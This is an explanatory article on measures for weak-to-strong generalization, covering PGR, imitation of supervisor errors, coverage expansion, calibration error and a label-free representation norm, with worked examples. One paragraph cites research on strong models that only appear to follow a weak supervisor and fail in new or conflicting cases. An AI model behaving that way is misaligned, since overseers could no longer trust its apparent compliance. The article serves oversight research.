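The team designed the confidence loss to stop the student from copying its supervisor's mistakes, and it reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. This is better evidence for the method than a higher PGR alone. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students. The team had not expected this, since a larger model has more capacity to fit the weak labels, including the wrong ones.

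Agreement is less informative when a model generates its answer, as in chess or maths, because there are many possible wrong answers. Of 300 problems that a supervisor gets wrong, a student might solve 120, repeat the supervisor's answer on 100 and give a new wrong answer on 80. PGR counts only the 120. Only the 100 repeated errors show imitation, so a report on a generative task should count them separately from the 80 new ones.

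### What if the supervisor leaves some examples unlabelled?

Some supervisors label only part of the data. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of two rules for judging the sentiment of a text. One labels a text positive if it contains "incredible", and the other labels it negative if it contains "horrible". The rules give no label to a text with neither word.

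Some proposed measures separate two effects that a single score combines. Pseudolabel correction means the student is more accurate than the weak labels on the examples they cover. Coverage expansion means the student also does well on examples the supervisor would leave unlabelled.

A student may achieve neither. One that only counts words can fit the weak labels perfectly by learning the two rules, and it will then do no better than guessing on texts the rules don't cover. When Lang and colleagues trained a linear probe on a pretrained model's representation of each text, the probe was more accurate than the rules where they applied and did reasonably well elsewhere.

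PGR is ambiguous here because W depends on how the experimenter scores a missing label. Suppose the rules cover 20% of the texts and are right on 90% of those. The student gets 95% right on the covered texts and 76.25% on the rest, or 80% overall, and the ceiling is 92%. If missing labels count as wrong, W is 18% and PGR is 0.84. If they count as guesses that are right half the time, W is 58% and PGR is 0.65. The student's accuracies on covered and uncovered texts don't depend on this choice.

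Lang and colleagues explain both effects with a property they call expansion. Roughly, this means that an example with a wrong label or no label has many neighbours with correct labels, such as paraphrases of the same text. A student that usually gives neighbours the same label can't reproduce the wrong label without also making mistakes on the neighbours, which would raise its training error. They prove that researchers can in principle check this property from a finite sample, and they report limited evidence that it holds on real data.

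Accuracy on labelled and unlabelled examples still leaves out a safety concern. Dong and colleagues cite *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang and colleagues, 2024), which studies strong models that appear to follow a weak supervisor but fail in new or conflicting cases. A good score on ordinary test questions would not rule this out. An experimenter would also have to test the student on cases its supervisor could not judge, or where the training goals conflict, and report those results separately.

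### Are the student's probabilities trustworthy?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. If a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 75 right, its ECE is 0.15.

PGR based on accuracy doesn't measure how well a student's confidence matches its accuracy. A student that gets 75% of a test right has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 if it is always 75% confident and 0.24 if it is always 99% confident. The difference matters if people plan to act on the student's confident answers and check the rest.

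Yao and colleagues measured both accuracy and ECE on the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people judged less harmful. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Training on correct labels, training on weak labels and testing each used 4,000 pairs of replies. Larger students were more accurate but tended to have higher ECEs. As the supervisor grew, the student's ECE first fell and then rose.

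When the smallest model in each family supervised the larger ones, extra passes through the weak labels made the students less accurate but better calibrated. Both scores moved towards the supervisor's, and the largest GPT-2 student fell below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%. Stopping training early would therefore have given a better PGR but a worse ECE.

The paper also gives a theoretical limit on the difference between the student's calibration error and its supervisor's, based on the KL divergence between their predictions. As stated, this limit can't hold for every pair of models. For example, a supervisor that assigns both answers a probability of 50% on every question of a balanced yes-or-no test is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. A student that always assigns the right answer a probability of 51% is never wrong, so its ECE is 0.49. Yet their predictions are so close that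 the formula allows a difference in ECE of only about 0.014. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that students take on their supervisors' calibration.

This example also shows the main weakness of calibration as a measure of success. The useless supervisor has a perfect ECE, while the student that answers every question correctly has a very poor one. Calibration error is worth reporting alongside accuracy but can't replace it.

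### Can researchers predict success without labels?

All of these measures except disagreement require correct labels for the test. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, propose a measure that requires none, and it can be calculated before the student is trained. The steps are:

1. Run both pretrained models on the same n unlabelled examples and record each model's internal representation of each example.
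2. For each model, keep the directions in which the representations vary most. Use them to build an n-by-n matrix K, whose entries show how similar the model's representations of two examples are.
3. Calculate M = (K/n) × (K/n + βI)⁻¹ for each model, where I is the identity matrix and β is a setting that stands for the regularisation in training.
4. Find the operator norm of M_s(I − M_w), where s is the strong model and w the weak one. This is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any list of labels.

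M keeps the patterns of labels that a model can learn from its representation and removes the others. M_s(I − M_w) therefore keeps the patterns that the strong model can learn and the weak one can't. The strong model would learn these from correct labels but can't learn them from the supervisor's labels. If the norm is close to 0, almost no such patterns exist, and the student should perform close to its ceiling.

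In one of the paper's examples, the true label has a variance of 1. The supervisor has a single useful feature, which is 60% signal and 40% noise, and the strong model has a feature without noise. The mean squared errors are 0.4 for the supervisor, 0.16 for the student and about 0 for the ceiling, so PGR is 0.6. The square of the norm is an upper limit on the squared distance between the student's predictions and the ceiling's. Here that limit is 0.4, but the actual squared distance is 0.16, because the limit is calculated for the worst possible labels, not the real ones. A variant, M_s(I − M_w)M_s, gives exactly 0.16 in this example, though in the experiments both versions predicted about equally well.

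Xue and colleagues tested the measure by fixing a strong model, changing the supervisor and checking whether a lower norm went with a lower student error:

| Strong model | Supervisors | Tasks | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | three properties of molecules | final layer |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | two sets of ethics questions | final layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | whole model |

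The last two rows cover 52 language models. Xue and colleagues report strong rank correlations between the norm and the student's error in all three settings. Among the smaller supervisors for Qwen-7B, the norm closely tracked the student's error even though model size was a poor guide to it.

The Qwen-7B results are the most relevant to practice because training changed the whole model, a case the theory doesn't cover. They also show the measure in the most favorable light, because Xue and colleagues tried 98 combinations of settings on each dataset and reported the best. Choosing the best combination requires knowing the students' real errors, which requires correct labels. But even the worst combination gave a correlation of around 0.6, so tuning can't account for the whole result. Someone without labels could expect a useful but less accurate ranking.

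The norm predicts which supervisor will produce the best student, and PGR is a poor guide to that choice. But the norm can't predict PGR itself, which also depends on W and C. It also doesn't use the labels, so it gives the same value for every task on the same examples. For a set of film reviews, it would be the same whether the task was to judge the sentiment or to tell whether the reviewer had read the book.

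### The measures side by side

| Measure | Inputs needed | Question answered | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR | W, S and C | What share of the gap did the student recover? | Unstable when the gap is small |
| Outperforming ratio | Errors of the student and of the strong model trained on the supervisor's correct labels | Is weak supervision better than a few correct labels? | Can rise when noisier labels make the student worse |
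| Absolute gain | W and S | How many points did the student gain over its supervisor? | Ignores how much there was to gain |
| Disagreement | Predictions of the supervisor and the student | How large must the gain be, at least? | Relies on conditions that are hard to check and that full finetuning breaks |
| Shares kept and fixed | Both models' answers to each question, and correct labels | Which mistakes did the student fix, and which did it add? | Noisy when the supervisor makes few mistakes |
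| Accuracy with and without weak labels | The student's answers, correct labels, and which examples the supervisor would label | Does the student do well where its supervisor gives no answer? | Only applies if the supervisor can abstain |
| Calibration error | The student's probabilities and correct labels | Does the student's confidence match its accuracy? | A useless model can get a perfect score |
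| Representation norm | Both models' representations of unlabelled examples | Which supervisor will produce the best student? | Ignores the task, and the best settings require labels to find |
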